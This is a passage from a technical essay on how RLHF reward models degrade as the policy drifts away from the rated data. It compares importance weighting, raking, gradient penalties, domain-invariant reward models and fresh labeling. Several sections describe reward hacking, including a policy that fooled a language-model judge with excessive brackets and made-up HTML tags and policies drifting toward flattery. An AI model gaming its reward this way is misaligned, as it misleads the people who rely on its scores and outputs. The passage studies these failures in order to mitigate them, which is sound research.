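where $w_1$ is the importance weight of a single prompt and response and $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average over the distribution that produced the training data. In large samples, $C^2$ is the actual sample size divided by Kish's effective size. If the effective size is 1% of the actual size, $C$ is 10, and a typical error of 0.1 on the rated responses allows an error of 1 in the average, the largest possible.

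Tang and colleagues also bound $C$ by the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy. Reducing the share of factual questions from 70% to 50% gives a prompt factor of 1.09. A policy whose log ratios have a standard deviation of 3 on every prompt gives a policy factor of about 90.

### Retraining on the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues argue that ordinary training is inconsistent, meaning that it can converge to the wrong answer even with unlimited data. As rated pairs accumulate, the reward model approaches the best fit to choices between the starting policy's responses, but updating the policy requires the best fit to choices between the current policy's responses. These two fits generally differ if the network can't represent people's preferences exactly, which follows from Shimodaira's result on misspecified models.

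Training with the exact importance weights converges to the right fit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its excess loss on the current policy's responses is at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C_\ell\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $W$ is the largest weight, $C_\ell$ is the largest possible loss, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the class of reward models can fit random labels. Both terms are proportional to $W$. With 278,496 pairs and 95% confidence, the second term alone reaches the largest possible loss when $W$ is about 194, so the bound is useless for weights like the 17,000 above.

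The exact weights do work in a toy problem where each response is just two numbers and the reward model has a single hidden layer of four units. Ordinary training improved the policy at first and then made it worse, while three rounds with reweighting brought it close to the best possible. For language models, Ackermann and colleagues reduce the variation in the weights drastically and then repeat this loop:

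1. Train the policy on 100,000 of its own responses, using the latest reward model.
2. Compute a new weight for every original preference pair.
3. Retrain the reward model on the same pairs and labels with the new weights.
4. Continue training the policy, now penalizing distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. Also reset the optimizer and the value function, a network that predicts the reward.

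The loop needs no new labels, but it took 19% longer than standard training. In most experiments, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, rather than people, labeled the training pairs and judged the results. The main task was summarizing Reddit posts. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary. Over three runs of each method, Pythia 1B, a small language model, averaged a win rate of 62.9% with standard training and 73.6% after three rounds of the new method.

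Win rates also rose in single runs with other models, for example from 80.5% to 89.6% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and from 64.9% to 79.8% for Pythia 6.9B. The gains on chatbot requests were only about three points. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%, so the improvement doesn't depend on one judge.

### How much the weights do

The weights in the language-model experiments are almost equal. Ackermann and colleagues raise each ratio to the power 0.001, which on its own would turn a log ratio of 300 into a weight of $e^{0.3}$, or 1.35. They also replace the denominator with a mixture of 90% the starting policy's probability and 10% the current policy's. This limits the ratio to 10 before they apply the power, so by their formula no weight can exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. Weights can move further from 1 for pairs that have become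 less probable, since a log ratio of −300 gives a weight of 0.74. Even if the log ratios had a standard deviation of 100, the power alone would keep the effective sample size at about 99% of the actual one.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the exponent roughly converts the ratio for a whole response into an average ratio per token. But a pair of 106-token responses contains 212 tokens, so averaging would require an exponent of 1/212, or about 0.005.

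The loop also changes the penalty and resets parts of the training, and an ablation on Pythia 1B tested these changes separately, with one run for each row:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, resetting the value function and optimizer | 60.0% |
| Standard, penalizing distance from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

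Changing the penalty's reference point accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained after two rounds, and for about two thirds of the gain after three. The full method beats this change alone by 1.1 points after two rounds and 4.2 after three. Win rates in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.9 points across runs, so the 1.1-point lead could easily be chance.

Ackermann and colleagues interpret the ablation as evidence for the corrected reward model, because neither partial version matched the full method. However, retraining can also help for a reason unrelated to the weights. A reward model retrained on the same pairs will probably make somewhat different mistakes, so a policy can't keep exploiting the old ones. A run that retrained the reward model with equal weights would help separate the two explanations, but they report no such run.

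The other evidence on the weights is also weak. Exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, with no mixture in the denominator, gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. All four beat standard training's 64.4%, but there is no sign that stronger or weaker weighting works better.

A later paper, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), strengthens the doubt by showing a large gain without any reweighting. The researchers kept one unweighted reward model throughout and only moved the penalty's reference point to the current policy at intervals. On the same summarization task, Pythia 1B reached 78.1%, compared with 62.2% when the reference stayed fixed. The 78.1% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 73.6%, because the training algorithm was different, the researchers tuned the penalty,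 and this approach takes many more steps. The gain also doesn't appear everywhere. On a chatbot dataset, moving the reference changed win rates by between −3.6 and +0.5 points.

The 2026 paper attributes the gain to how sharply the reward changes around the policy. Errors in a reward model are often narrow peaks, where a small change to a response sharply raises its score. Training long enough between moves of the reference point seems to settle the policy in flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. The researchers also tried penalizing steep gradients directly, with no penalty on distance. This gave the best results on the chatbot data at all three model sizes. At the largest size, it scored 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for the usual penalty. In another experiment with a strong gradient penalty, the reward model was more accurate on the current policy's responses than on the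 starting policy's.

Weighting, as a survey statistician would use it, makes the rated sample resemble the policy's responses. The gradient penalty does the reverse by keeping the policy among responses the reward model can score reliably. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty can still fail if the reward model is wrong over a broad, flat region. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete.

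### Matching averages instead of ratios

Calibration is a compromise between exact ratios, which are far too variable, and flattened ones, which barely differ from equal weights. One untested proposal is for the developer to generate several thousand pairs of responses from the current policy and compute a few averages, such as response length, the share of responses with lists, the mix of topics, and some features of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The developer would then rake the original preference pairs, adjusting their weights until their weighted averages match those of the new pairs. The developer can make these population averages as precise as necessary by generating more pairs, which takes only computing time.

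Raking also has the right mathematical form. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the best policy as an exponential tilt of the starting one. The logarithm of a pair's importance weight is then

$$\log w = b\,\big[r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big] - 2\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. Raking weights are exponentials of a linear function of the auxiliary variables. If the score is close to linear in length, lists and the other matched features, and $\log Z(x)$ is close to linear in features of the prompt, raking approximately recovers the importance weights without multiplying anything over tokens. A policy that mainly learned to write longer responses with more lists is therefore the favorable case.

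Even then, matching averages works only for moderate shifts. Suppose response lengths are normally distributed with the same spread before and after training. Matching the average length in both positions of a pair leaves an effective sample size of $e^{-2d^2}$ times the actual one, where $d$ is the shift in standard deviations. That is 61% for a shift of half a standard deviation and 14% for one standard deviation. The 87-word increase in *Better Call Reward* was 1.89 standard deviations, which would leave less than 0.1%.

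Calibration also can't represent responses that have no counterpart in the data. In one experiment by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, a policy learned to fool a language-model judge with excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags. If no rated response contains such tags, no weights can match their frequency in the policy's output, and raking has no solution. That failure would at least clearly warn the developer, as would a collapse in effective sample size. Flattened ratios give no warning, because they produce usable-looking weights however far the policy has moved. Calibration gives none either if the developer leaves tags out of the features.

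A fair test would retrain three versions of the reward model in each round, one with equal weights, one with flattened ratios and one with raked weights, then compare them on newly labeled responses from the current policy.

### Making the reward model ignore the shift

Another approach changes what the reward model learns rather than how responses are weighted. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) train a reward model on preference pairs from one domain and unlabeled responses from another. One part of the network learns to predict people's choices, and another learns to tell the two domains apart. The layers they share are trained to make the domains impossible to tell apart, so the scores rely on features that look alike in both.

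Their theorem bounds the error in the new domain by

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{1}{2}K\,W_1,$$

where $K$ limits how fast the score can change and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one would have to move probability to turn one domain's distribution into the other's. Unlike an importance weight, this distance stays meaningful when the domains don't overlap at all.

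The method raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labels were in English and the test was in Korean, Thai or Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when the training text was polished and the test text was informal. It did less well when the content changed a lot, from labeled short argument fragments to a test on whole student essays. There it raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.51 to 0.56, while training on labeled essays gave 0.86.

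None of these shifts came from training a policy, and policy training creates a special difficulty. A policy may drift toward flattery because the reward model overrates it. If flattery distinguishes the new responses from the old, the shared layers will tend to discard it. The reward model might then stop rewarding flattery, but it couldn't learn to penalize it.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead gives the reward model information about the policy's internal state, so that its scores can adapt during training. In one example, a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Adapting to the policy may help detect such patterns, but the policy's internal state contains no information about what people think of a new kind of response.

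### Asking raters again

New labels provide that information. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of labeling. In each round, a large reward model, standing in for raters, compared the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, and they then retrained a small reward model, followed by the policy. With one round, quality collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point. After four rounds, the methods that restarted the policy from the original model each round avoided the collapse.

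Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because it used four times as much data. But training on the latest 1,000 prompts alone also clearly beat a single round, so fresher labels help too. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained. When training continued from an overoptimized policy, the new policy often failed to recover.

Repeated retraining may also never settle, because each new reward model changes the responses again. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which founded the theory of models that change their own data, shows that retraining converges under conditions that include a strongly convex loss (one with a single, well-curved minimum). According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), the standard results also require the population to respond only weakly to the model, relative to that curvature. These conditions may not hold here,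 because a neural network's loss isn't strongly convex and a weak penalty makes the policy respond strongly to small changes in score. Even if retraining converged, the result might not be good. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) proves that plain retraining can settle on a suboptimal model even when the shifts are simple.

Labeling new responses from the current policy can make importance weights usable again, because it supplies overlap that weighting can't create. Suppose 10% of all rated pairs actually come from the current policy and 90% from the starting one. The correct denominator is then the mixture that Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama used, and no exact weight can exceed 10. The effective sample size is therefore at least about 10% of the number of pairs, however far the policy has moved.

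But if the policy has moved very far, the exact weights for the older pairs are close to zero, and Wolf and colleagues got better results by keeping those pairs at equal weight. One likely reason is that their policy restarted from the original model each round, so the reward model had to score old kinds of responses as well as new ones. A developer who restarts the policy should therefore weight toward the whole range of responses it will produce during training, not just the final ones.

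The new pairs also need the right mix of raters. If a tenth of the pairs carry nearly all the weight and only a few older people judged those pairs, their judgments largely determine how the reward model represents older users' views of the new responses.
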